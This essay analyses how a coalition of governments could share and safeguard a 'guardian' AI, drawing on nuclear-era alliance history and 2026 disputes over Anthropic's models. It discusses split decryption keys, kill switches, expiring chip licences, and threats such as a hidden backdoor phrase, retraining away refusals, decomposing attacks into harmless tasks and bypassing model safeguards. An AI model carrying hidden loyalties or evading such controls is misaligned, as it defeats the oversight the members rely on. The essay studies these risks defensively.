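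President Charles de Gaulle told President Kennedy in Paris in 1961 that he thought the United States would use nuclear weapons only if it felt that its own territory was directly threatened, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961). Kennedy answered that defending Europe and defending America were the same thing, and asked how France would persuade the Germans that it would use its bomb for them. De Gaulle accepted that France too would use its weapons only for itself, though he pointed out that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic. Kennedy's question exposes a weakness in national programmes as a remedy for abandonment, since each new one protects its owner and leaves the next country with the same doubt.

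*Unfit for purpose*, a study of French nuclear weapons up to 1974, questions how far the search for security explains them. France chose its bombers before it had a strategy for using them. The bombers couldn't reach Moscow even with refuelling in flight. The study finds that neither allies nor adversaries believed French nuclear threats, and it dates a credible, independent force to 1974 at the earliest, twenty years after the programme began. Fear of abandonment, prestige and the programme's momentum probably all mattered.

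French leaders also saw the bomb as a way to draw the United States into a war. De Gaulle told one of his ministers in 1963 that the American alliance didn't oblige the United States to join France right away, and called the French force "the starter". If France fired first, the United States might have to follow. So a weapon that France built partly because it feared abandonment could have entrapped its ally. A member with a modest AI of its own might entrap a guardian coalition in a similar way, for example by hacking the rival's army and leaving the guardian to deal with the response.

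### Would members build their own AI?

Members of a guardian coalition would have much the same reasons to doubt their protector as France had. They would depend on a decision made elsewhere, perhaps by a government with more to lose than they had. In June 2026 several of them also saw how quickly Washington could withdraw an AI model. But most of NATO's members never built nuclear weapons. They accepted American protection despite its uncertainties, because the alternative was expensive and might have lost them the alliance.

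A national AI would also be weaker insurance than nuclear weapons. Vigilant describes French strategy as deterrence "from the weak to the strong". France can deter Russia, which has more than 5,000 warheads, with four submarines and a few dozen aircraft, because even a small number of nuclear explosions would be intolerable. A second-best AI has no comparable advantage. It might protect its owner's networks and check some of what the guardian's controllers say, but it probably couldn't stop or replace a superintelligence. A member that feared abandonment might get more security from nuclear weapons than from its own AI, at least while nobody had found a way to defeat those weapons.

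Some members are already looking for a second source of nuclear protection. In March 2026 President Macron invited European allies to join French nuclear exercises and possibly host French nuclear forces, and eight countries agreed to talks. Three of the eight (Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) are among MacAskill's nine founders, but France is not. Under Macron's offer, France alone would decide whether to use the weapons, so Kennedy's question still applies.

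Members would be most tempted to start a national AI programme before the guardian was finished, because afterwards the project could detect a large training run and might be able to stop it. Members that were still worried by then would be more likely to keep the means to start a programme, such as chips, engineers and a model just small enough not to need the project's approval. Their partners would have to judge whether they were insuring themselves against abandonment or preparing to leave.

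## When the strongest member shuts its partners out

The strongest member of a coalition can defect without leaving it. It can keep the guardian AI running but shut its partners out, so that only its own government gives the orders and gets the benefits. The excluded partners lose their say in every later decision, whereas a member abandoned in a crisis keeps its vote and may get help next time. The exclusion may also happen when nobody is threatening them.

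Shutting partners out also differs from sending soldiers to seize a partner's data centre, because the member already has what it needs. The computers are on its soil and the engineers are under its laws, so it only has to order the engineers to stop serving foreigners. Its own citizens may see this as ordinary regulation.

The strongest member is more tempted to exclude its partners as they become less useful. Suppose the guardian produces benefits worth 10 a year, of which the strongest member keeps 6 and its partners get 4. Without the partners' money, chips and researchers, the guardian would produce only 5, so the strongest member does better to share. But if the guardian later learns to do most of the partners' work and would produce 9 without them, the strongest member gains 3 a year by excluding them.

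### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain and the United States pooled their atomic research during the Second World War. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill set the terms at Quebec on 19 August 1943. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to give information to third parties. The agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian.

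Other terms favoured the United States. The two countries would not duplicate large plants, so the Americans built them. Britain and the United States would exchange research freely, but share information about the design and operation of plants only as far as the war effort required. Because the United States was paying most of the cost, its president would decide which industrial advantages Britain could have after the war. Years later, an MP complained in the Commons that Britain had "handed over to America a great national asset" (Hansard (1951)).

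In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short note, or aide-mémoire, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park. Under its terms, full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy of the note. They had to ask the British for one, according to a footnote to Churchill's letter in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

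In November 1945, the new leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, joined Canada in promising "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what this meant, according to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Britain wanted help building reactors to make plutonium. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed it. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated over uranium, where they gained most, but much less where Britain would gain.

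Congress settled the argument in August 1946 with the McMahon Act, which stopped American officials from sharing atomic secrets with any other country. Members of Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Churchill later said Senator Brien McMahon had told him that Congress would not have passed the act if it had known about the agreement.

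The secrecy that protected the bomb project during the war also left few people to defend the promise afterwards. Neither legislature had ratified the agreement, and even the British War Cabinet had not learned its details, as Churchill and Attlee acknowledged in 1954 (Hansard (1954)). By the time the war ended, Roosevelt was dead and Churchill was out of office. Once the McMahon Act was in force, American officials could not honour the promise without breaking the law. The governments couldn't easily replace it with a new agreement either, because American negotiators thought they might have to register one with the United Nations and feared that publishing it would harm the talks there on international control.

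The American case was stronger than British complaints suggested. An elected legislature can reasonably refuse to be bound by a secret deal it has never seen. A British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had just confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. American officials also worried that plutonium reactors in Britain would be exposed to attack in another war. The Quebec Agreement was mainly about winning the war, so it gave Britain only a weak claim to American help with peacetime plants. But the Hyde Park note did promise peacetime cooperation. The United States broke that promise, although most of the officials responsible probably didn't know about it.

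### How Britain lost its veto

Britain still had its right of consent under the Quebec Agreement. It had wanted this right partly because an American nuclear attack in Europe might bring reprisals against Britain. In November 1947 Robert Lovett, the US Under Secretary of State, explained this to two senators who wanted the clause removed. One of them, Arthur Vandenberg, said he would propose conditions on American aid to Britain if the negotiations failed, according to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*.

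Britain could bargain with its stock of about 3,200 tons of uranium, which the American bomb programme needed. Its negotiators arrived in Washington with orders not to ship any of it, went home to consult, and returned ready to give up most of it. The settlement of 7 January 1948 also ended the right of consent. In return, Britain kept a limited exchange of information. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, Lovett (1948) told Congress that the terms appeared "heavily loaded in our favor".

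Britain felt the loss of its veto less than three years later. In November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering using the bomb against Chinese forces, and Attlee flew to Washington. Truman assured Attlee that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain, but refused to put this in writing, saying that a man's word was no better for being written down. According to *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* and the papers filed with it, American officials then left the assurance out of their official account and pressed the British to delete it from theirs. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged but kept it in their own.

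Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952 and hydrogen bombs in 1957. In 1958, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed Americans, Congress changed the law to let the government share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress by themselves. Britain signed a new agreement that July. It therefore recovered the partnership, but not its veto, after twelve years, when it needed help much less than in 1946.

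### The order of 12 June 2026

The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* compared the McMahon Act with Washington's June 2026 order to Anthropic. The order was less of a betrayal than the Act, because allied governments had not built Anthropic's models or been promised a share in controlling them.

The allies may also have had less access to lose than early accounts suggested. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 on 2 June. But in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published that day, Anthropic offered about 150 more organisations an older model, Mythos Preview. An ENISA official said at the time that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 until 9 June, and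 then mostly to vetted organisations. It released Fable 5, a more restricted version for the public, at the same time. Allies kept Mythos Preview throughout, according to *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026).

The Commerce Department's letter barred every foreign national from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. For two weeks this was closer to a recall than to exclusion, since Americans had lost access too. On 26 June the department let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The first of these partners were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

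The department feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

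The government had good reason to worry about the models. A senator said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. If officials believed that anyone could unlock the same abilities in a public model, acting first and making exceptions later was defensible. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company's chief executive had refused. Letting companies release dangerous technology also puts a government's allies at risk.

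This argument supports withdrawing Fable 5 from the public better than it supports barring vetted allies from Mythos 5. The department's concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But the department had never used those grounds to demand a licence for every foreigner in the world. It also treated remote access to a model as an export, although its published advice since 2009 had said that remote use of software was not one. The order locked out Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had loosened controls on chip sales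 to China.

The Economist suspects that the government mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, with which it had been quarrelling for months, and used export controls because they were convenient. If so, the allies lost access because of a domestic dispute. A guardian's partners could lose access the same way, even if no one in Washington had decided to betray them.

### Who got the models back

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on rules for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

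Sources disagree about how widely access to Mythos 5 was restored. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 1 July that access to both models was restored, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say the same of Europe's access. But an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) says that only approved organisations based in the United States got Mythos 5 back at that point. Later evidence fits the Associated Press report better. The British institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, but the European Commission confirmed ENISA's access only on 10 September, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that there was a newer version by then, Mythos 5.1, which neither agency had received.

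Later that month the White House asked for American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. Its reason was that the companies are American, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). This delays the British institute without shutting it out, but makes its access depend on an American decision each time.

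### "Trusted partners"

G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the order. Several delegations asked Lutnick about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Diplomats argued that sharing would help the allies stay ahead of China. The leaders ended the summit by promising closer coordination on AI, but they were still discussing the scheme (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)).

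Their reactions mixed anger with caution. President Macron of France called the order "strictly nationalist", but was glad that American officials saw the danger of such models, according to another Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to "mutual interest" (The National, 2026). An official from the United Arab Emirates wanted trusted partners to help design the controls rather than have the controls imposed on them.

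None of them had much leverage. In the same month, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). They promised to help secure the supply of chips and minerals for American AI while the US government was still deciding whether they could use it.

A "trusted partner" scheme would be worth less than the committee seats and veto Britain had in 1943, because a partner would have only revocable permission to use a model.

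### What made exclusion possible

The atomic case shows that the United States has broken a promise to its closest ally about a weapon they developed together. The 2026 case involved no such promise, so it is weak evidence of whether Washington would break a treaty, but it shows how fast a government can cut off foreign users when it has power over the company that serves them. If a guardian project were advancing at ten times today's pace, even an 18-day interruption would set an excluded partner back by the equivalent of six months' progress at today's pace.

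Location mattered in both cases. Britain could not run plants in Tennessee and Washington State, and ENISA could not run a model whose weights were on Anthropic's computers. MacAskill's plan puts half of the computers outside the United States, but these would help only if the partners could run the guardian on them, which they couldn't do with only part of the divided weights.

The strongest member's legal authority is harder to share. Washington could command Anthropic because it is an American company, and the company that MacAskill's project hired would probably be American too. A guardian treaty would be public and ratified, so nobody could overlook it as Congress overlooked the Quebec Agreement. But under American law, a later act of Congress overrides a treaty within the United States, so the project's American staff might have to obey the act even if it violated the treaty.

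Britain could recover from being shut out because its scientists had worked on the bomb in America and took much of what they had learned home, though they knew less about making plutonium. A customer who has only sent questions to a model learns almost nothing about how to build one. Partners in a guardian project would be better placed to recover if their own engineers worked on every part of it. The strongest member would also find it harder to exclude partners whose engineers it relied on. Helen Toner of Georgetown University thought the June order could not last because American AI companies employ so many foreigners that barring them would stop the companies' research. Partners would lose some of this protection as AI took over the research.

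Finally, the partners had no good alternative. Britain needed six years after the McMahon Act to test a bomb, but even a few bombs were useful. Allies shut out of a guardian might not be able to buy the chips for a replacement. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, asked whether an administration that had just refused allies Fable would sell them enough chips to train their own version. Members could use the chipmaking machines and materials they supply as leverage, as Britain could use its uranium. But Britain gave up both its uranium and its veto in the same settlement, because it needed American aid more than the United States needed British consent.

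## Stopping one member from taking over the guardian

A member redirects the guardian AI when it makes the guardian serve that member's aims while the coalition still formally exists. The other members may not notice, whereas they would know at once if the strongest member shut them out, because they would lose access. The nine governments could still meet and vote, and the guardian could still stop engineered viruses, while also reading the partners' diplomatic messages for one member or ignoring that member's secret weapons programme.

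Under MacAskill's voting rules, the United States could decide much of the guardian's internal work by itself, so it could redirect the guardian to some extent without breaking any rule. Technical safeguards are meant to stop a member that goes beyond what the rules allow.

### Soldiers, laws and staff

A host state could send soldiers to occupy a data centre, but everybody would probably see it. In 1946 *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* relied on similar visibility in its plan to control atomic energy. It proposed spreading internationally owned plants among several countries, so that a country that seized the plants on its soil would clearly signal warlike intent. The others would then have time, and plants of their own, to prepare a response. Members of a guardian coalition might not have that time, because a member that seized a running guardian could use it the same day.

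A government could also use its own law to command the company that runs the guardian. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the American president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. It is disputed whether the act would let the government take charge of AI development, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. But the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which withheld a model, took effect within hours, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. To redirect the guardian, a government would instead order the company to use a model, and might forbid it to tell the partners.

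The least visible method is for one member's staff to gain undue influence over the guardian's training or instructions. If most of the engineers come from one country, their examples of acceptable government conduct may resemble what their own government does, even if nobody is plotting. If the guardian then sided with that country in 60 per cent of close disputes instead of half, it would favour the country in about 12 of the first 20. A fair guardian would have a one-in-four chance of favouring it at least that often. The partners would need about a hundred disputes before the pattern looked suspicious.

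Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a project run by the US government have a board that must approve new training runs and any wider permissions for the AI. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause or object anonymously through a representative. The project would also prepare a response to an internal power grab. A coalition could adopt all of these measures and put engineers from several members on every training team. But the measures depend on people noticing and objecting, and a project that hands its research over to AI will employ fewer people who can do this.

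### Splitting the key

Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights, if technically feasible, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founding members agreed. It suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing for this.

In the simplest version, any two holders can recover a secret number, say 7. Someone draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, and gives each holder one point on the line. Two holders can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One holder learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six holders out of nine, the method replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine, and five holders who pool their points still learn nothing about the secret.

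In practice the secret would be a short key that decrypts the weights. Every founding member could keep a complete encrypted copy of the weights, so a member that seized one data centre would not deprive the others of the guardian. The coalition could also lose up to three shares without locking itself out. The members would have to create the key jointly, because anyone who ever saw the whole key could keep a copy.

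Unlocking the guardian takes shares from six of the nine founders, so any four can block its use by withholding theirs. The United States would need five partners to unlock it. If American pressure had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding with each of the eight, independently, the United States would get five or more only 6 per cent of the time. If the chance with each were 50 per cent, it would get five or more 36 per cent of the time, so the protection is much weaker if most of the partners depend on Washington for their defence.

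Any six of the other eight founders could also unlock the weights without the United States, which is absent from 28 of the 84 possible groups of six. Six partners with about 11 per cent of the equity between them could start the guardian on computers in their own countries. This would break the voting rules, but the encryption wouldn't prevent it. Forethought meant the split key to guard against American defection, but as described it also allows six smaller members to redirect the guardian against the United States.

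The United States would probably refuse such a system, but the coalition could overcome that objection by encrypting the weights twice. The United States would hold one key, and any five of the other eight founders could rebuild the second. The American Thor missiles stationed in Britain until 1963 are a rough precedent, since they needed both a British and an American officer's key. The United States would still need five partners, but they could no longer act without it. This would also let the United States block the guardian by itself, though it could come close to that anyway by withdrawing the half of the computers on its soil.

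*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a different arrangement for a model that allies train together. If security were good enough, the project could send the full weights to a licensed company or agency in each participating country. No member could then cut another off from the model. But each member could redirect its own copy of the guardian, and thieves could steal the weights from any of nine places.

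### Once the guardian is running

Splitting the decryption key among the members protects a guardian's weights while they are in storage. But chips need the decrypted weights to run the guardian, and a guardian on duty day and night is always running. A host that takes over the building may therefore be able to keep a working copy and never need the other members' key shares again.

Special chips might stop one member from taking over the guardian. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a security processor that enforces rules about how the chip is used. The AI's weights would leave the chip only in encrypted form, and only certain other chips could decrypt them. A group of states could set the rules together. But early versions might have to compromise on security.

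Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a thief might need to break into only one chip to extract a powerful model. They suggest examining about one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. If a member had tampered with a thousand chips, this check would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, but it would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a single tampered chip. Such checks are therefore better at stopping a member from building a secret data centre than from stealing the guardian.

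Aarne and Petrie also describe a design for countries that don't trust each other's engineers. Each chip would have two security processors from different blocs, and would lock itself if their outputs differed. In a guardian coalition, American engineers might design one processor, and Dutch and Japanese engineers the other.

Even so, the host has major advantages. It commands the police outside the building and can cut off the electricity or expel the partners' inspectors, which makes it the most dangerous kind of insider. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that confining weights to a few sites requires security against insiders, and that another party must be able to verify this security. Developing protection against the most capable states could take many years.

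### Kill switches

If a host seizes the guardian, the other members may want to shut it down. Forethought proposes fitting the data centres with kill switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to". That wording could mean that any one founder can use them or that several must act together. The draft treaty doesn't settle which, because it mentions neither the switches nor the split key.

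If any founder can use the shutdown switches alone, each can stop a takeover but can also blackmail the rest, for example by threatening to shut the guardian down unless they support it in a border dispute. The threat is most believable from a member that gains little from the guardian. An excluded rival could also frighten the most vulnerable member into shutting the guardian down just before an attack. If several founders must approve a shutdown, the host state may secure the building before they agree.

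The right number depends on how members behave in each kind of crisis. Suppose that, during a takeover, each of the host's eight partners has a 60 per cent chance of using its switch in time. Suppose also that, during a rival's attack, each of the nine members has a 5 per cent chance of giving in to threats and using its switch.

| Members needed | Chance of stopping a takeover | Chance of disarming the guardian in an attack |
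|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 37% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 32% | about one in a million |

Requiring three members looks much the best on these numbers. But the numbers are based on the assumption that members succeed or fail independently, and a host that jammed communications would silence all eight partners at once. A group of three could also blackmail the others.

Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches. It mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. No member could then disarm the whole guardian. But if each founder owned the chips on its own soil, the eight partners could destroy all of theirs and the United States would still have its half.

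An international institution could hold the switch instead, as *Taking control* (2023) proposed for a single global project. A member government then couldn't use the switch for blackmail, but a member that captured the institution would control both the switch and the guardian.

### Permission that expires

A host can defeat an ordinary kill switch by blocking the signal that tells the computers to stop. Chips that stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue would be harder to defeat. Aarne and Petrie describe chips whose rules expire after perhaps three months unless the participating states sign an update. If the guardian needed a new licence signed by six of the nine founders, a host that had seized it would again need five partners, and the others could stop it by not signing.

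A host trying to take over the guardian would probably act just after a renewal to get the full licence period, and three months is a long time during an intelligence explosion. A one-day licence would leave the host very little time, but a rival could then disarm the guardian within a day by cutting communications between the capitals.

The chips could be limited to a short list of permitted tasks when a licence expired. A guardian might still watch for engineered viruses and protect its members' networks, but be unable to attack anyone. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar fallback for AI chips in general, and think it would be technically very difficult to build into early versions.

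If licences expire, members can blackmail one another by threatening not to renew them. Aarne and Petrie would require fewer states to extend the existing rules than to change them. But if one signature were enough, a host could renew its own licence indefinitely. They also warn that a state could secretly learn to bypass the limits on its own chips, then refuse to sign the other members' renewals, so that their computers shut down while its own kept running. Or it could report some chips as lost in transit and run them under the old rules in a secret data centre.

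### American locks on bombs in Europe

The United States faced a similar problem when it stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. American custodians were supposed to keep control of the weapons until the president released them, but some of the weapons were already mounted on allied aircraft and missiles. In 1960 a group from Congress saw allied planes on a runway, loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single young American soldier.

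President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons until there were plans to fit locks, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Officials worried about "an ally seizing a weapon" as well as a deranged soldier firing one. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) says the original motive for the locks was to prevent allies from using the weapons.

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, whether American or allied forces held them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who expected the work to cost about $23 million and finish by August 1964. Longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs would not work without a numerical code. On some bombs, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug.

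Wiesner thought the locks would "certainly deter unauthorized use" by the troops who held the weapons. But the locks couldn't yet guarantee that a foreign power would never manage to use a weapon it had seized. That guarantee would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock.

No ally is known to have tried to fire an American weapon, so it's hard to say how much the locks prevented. But the locks have made some crises less alarming. After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut the power to Incirlik air base, where the United States was thought to store about 50 nuclear bombs, and arrested its Turkish commander. Turkey could have surrounded the bombs, but it couldn't easily have used them without the codes.

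Only the Americans held those codes, so the locks could stop a host country from using the weapons on its own but could not stop the United States from doing so. Italy wanted control over the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory. The National Security Archive reports elsewhere that Britain had written understandings about consultation, but that Washington kept them loose to preserve its "freedom of action" and the British asked for them again whenever either country changed leaders.

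A guardian coalition would have to reverse this arrangement. The United States would be both the guardian's main host and the member most able to redirect it, so foreign governments would need to hold codes for a machine on American soil. As far as anyone knows, no American president has let foreign governments hold such codes for nuclear weapons at home.

A lock also works less well for an AI than for a bomb, because a guardian has to be unlocked to do its daily work, while a bomb can stay locked until somebody uses it. Model weights are easier to copy than a bomb, since copying them takes only a data connection and enough storage rather than a factory.

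People who fear that a lock won't open in time in an emergency may weaken it themselves. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that nobody would lose time looking for them. The Air Force later replied that it had never used such a code to enable a missile. A guardian's operators would feel the same pressure to keep a spare key or a standing approval ready.

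### A guardian that refuses

The coalition could also train the guardian to refuse unauthorised orders, so that it wouldn't help a member that had seized the building, the key and the staff.

The guardian would first have to recognise who has lawful authority. It could check that an order carried signatures from six governments, but a signature proves only that somebody used the right key, and a general might have taken the key in a coup. People also often disagree about who lawfully governs a country. In 2019 more than 50 governments recognised Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president, while others continued to recognise Nicolás Maduro. If something similar happened in a member state, the guardian would have to decide whose signature counted, or stop counting that state's signature until the other members agreed on who governed it.

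A host could also deceive the guardian, because it would control most of what the guardian saw. It might show the guardian false reports that an attack had destroyed the other eight capitals and that emergency powers now applied. Requiring six valid signatures for every action would prevent this trick, but it would also stop the guardian from acting after a real attack on the capitals.

Orders with valid signatures might still exceed the mandate. Aarne and Petrie imagine AI-controlled drones trained to refuse offensive actions, in a way other states can verify, though they call this one of the most speculative ideas in their study. They admit it's hard to say which strikes on an adversary's territory count as defensive. A member could also hide an attack by dividing it into harmless-looking tasks, such as mapping a network and then testing it for flaws.

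Current models do not respect unstated limits reliably enough. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were following their instructions, and that the operators had not reliably enforced any boundaries. A guardian would need to understand the limits of its authority even when they were not written in its instructions.

When the guardian refuses an order, it should probably stop work and notify all nine members. If it also fought the host government, it would be acting on its own political judgement, and a mistake could start a war inside the coalition.

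The members would also have to trust whoever trained the guardian. An engineer could train it to behave impartially in every test but obey one government when given a secret phrase. Other members could examine the training data and have their own engineers repeat parts of the training, but nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a large model has no hidden loyalty.

A host with the decrypted weights could also retrain the guardian. Fairly modest retraining can remove most refusals from today's models. Refusal would therefore be more useful if the chips also needed a regularly renewed licence to run. If retraining took three weeks and the licence expired after one, the chips would stop before the guardian obeyed the host. The host would then have to get around the licence check as well, and the other members would have time to respond.

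## When a member leaves or is expelled

A member that distrusts the safeguards, or keeps losing votes, may stop taking part in the coalition. It can withdraw by announcing that it is leaving and giving up its vote, or the others can expel it by taking its vote away, usually for breaking the rules. It may also stay but quietly stop cooperating, for example by sending its weakest engineers, taking weeks to approve routine requests, or keeping its data centre closed indefinitely for repairs. The others may find this the hardest to deal with, because the member keeps its vote and its access to secrets, and each delay has an innocent explanation.

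Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal or expulsion. For treaties without such a clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least 12 months' notice. If a member seriously breaks the treaty, the others can end it for that member only by unanimous agreement, so one friendly government could block an expulsion. But the draft lists enforcement among the decisions that need two-thirds of the votes, and members with that many votes might claim that enforcement includes expulsion.

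### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of an organisation that is getting worse can either leave (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). Complaints carry more weight if the member might otherwise leave. But if leaving is very easy, the members who care most may go first. In a guardian coalition, these might be the governments that most want to limit the guardian.

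*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns the idea into a game between a citizen and a government, which also fits a member and its coalition. Suppose the coalition takes something worth 1 from the Netherlands, such as control over the guardian's computers on Dutch soil. The Netherlands gets 0 if it accepts this and E if it leaves. It can also protest, which lowers its payoff by c, and still leave if the coalition ignores it. Continued Dutch cooperation is worth L to the coalition.

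If the coalition ignores the protest and the Netherlands leaves, the coalition keeps the 1 it took. If the coalition gives way, it gets L. A protest therefore works only if E is above 0, which makes the threat to leave believable, and L is above 1.

Suppose Dutch chipmaking machines make L equal to 3, leaving is worth E = 0.2 and protesting costs 0.1. The protest succeeds, and the Netherlands ends up with 0.9. If the guardian later learns to design machines that other members can build, L might fall to 0.5, and the coalition would rather lose the Netherlands than give in. The threat to leave also fails if life outside the coalition becomes so bad that E drops below 0, even if the Dutch machines are still indispensable. Forethought's plan could cause this early on, because it bars countries that are not in good standing from AI-related trade.

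Members of a coalition may be unhappy even if they don't quarrel. In the model, a member with no believable threat stays loyal because it can do nothing else. A lack of protests can also mean that members are strong, because a coalition that knows a protest would succeed may avoid provoking one. Clark and colleagues count neglect as a kind of exit, because people who neglect a relationship accept the change but alter their behaviour. A member that would lose too much by leaving openly may still be able to neglect the coalition.

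### What a leaver can take or withhold

A departing member may have several things that the coalition wants back:

| Item | What the leaver can do | Can the coalition recover it without coercion? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Use their knowledge to build another AI | It can hire some of them |
| Encrypted weights | Keep a copy and look for the key | No |
| Decrypted weights | Run its own guardian | No |
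| Data centres on its soil | Cut the power or use the chips itself | It can buy back the chips, or move the work elsewhere |
| Chipmaking equipment | Stop exporting and servicing it | It can pay for continued supply or build substitutes |
| Key share | Withhold it or give it to others | It can ask for the share back, but not rule out a copy |

A departing member might agree to delete its copy of the weights, but nobody could prove that it had deleted every copy. An old copy loses value as the guardian improves. If AI is improving ten times as fast as today, a copy taken six months ago is missing progress that would take five years at today's pace. It may still be capable enough to endanger other countries.

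Intelsat, the satellite organisation, shared all its technical information with its members. Forethought suggests that an AGI project could share less, giving each founder only an encrypted piece of the weights. That would limit what a departing member could take. But a member whose engineers knew less would find it harder to recover from being shut out.

### Six shares out of nine

In the earlier example, nine founding members each hold a share of the key that decrypts the guardian's weights, and any six shares are enough. Each departure makes it harder for the remaining founders to reach six. The table assumes that each of them independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing:

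| Founders remaining | How many must agree | Chance of unlocking the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | any 6 | 99% |
| 8 | any 6 | 96% |
| 7 | any 6 | 85% |
| 6 | all 6 | 53% |
| 5 | not enough shares | 0 |

If three founders leave, the encryption requires all six remaining founders to agree, so each of them has a veto. The voting rules may require only two-thirds of the remaining founders, in which case four could lawfully approve a decision that the encryption still blocks.

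If four of the nine members leave, the remaining five can't unlock the weights, which takes six shares. A guardian that was already running might continue, but the five couldn't restart it from storage without a share from one of the former members. Any of the four could supply it, so they might undercut one another. If they acted together, they would have a veto over the guardian without any of the duties of membership.

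The members can avoid this by issuing new shares in time. After three departures, the remaining six could decrypt the weights, encrypt them again with a new key, and divide that key so that any four of the six can use it. They must do this before a fourth founder leaves, because decrypting the weights takes six of the old shares.

The old shares still open old copies of the weights. Three former members who have kept an encrypted copy need only three more old shares, which they might steal or buy from officials in the remaining countries. The old key becomes useless once four of the six remaining founders have destroyed their old shares and every copy of them, because at most five shares are then left. Each founder would have to trust that the others had done this, since a share is a number and anyone who has seen it could have written it down. If the members divided the same key again instead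 of making a new one, the old shares would open the new weights too.

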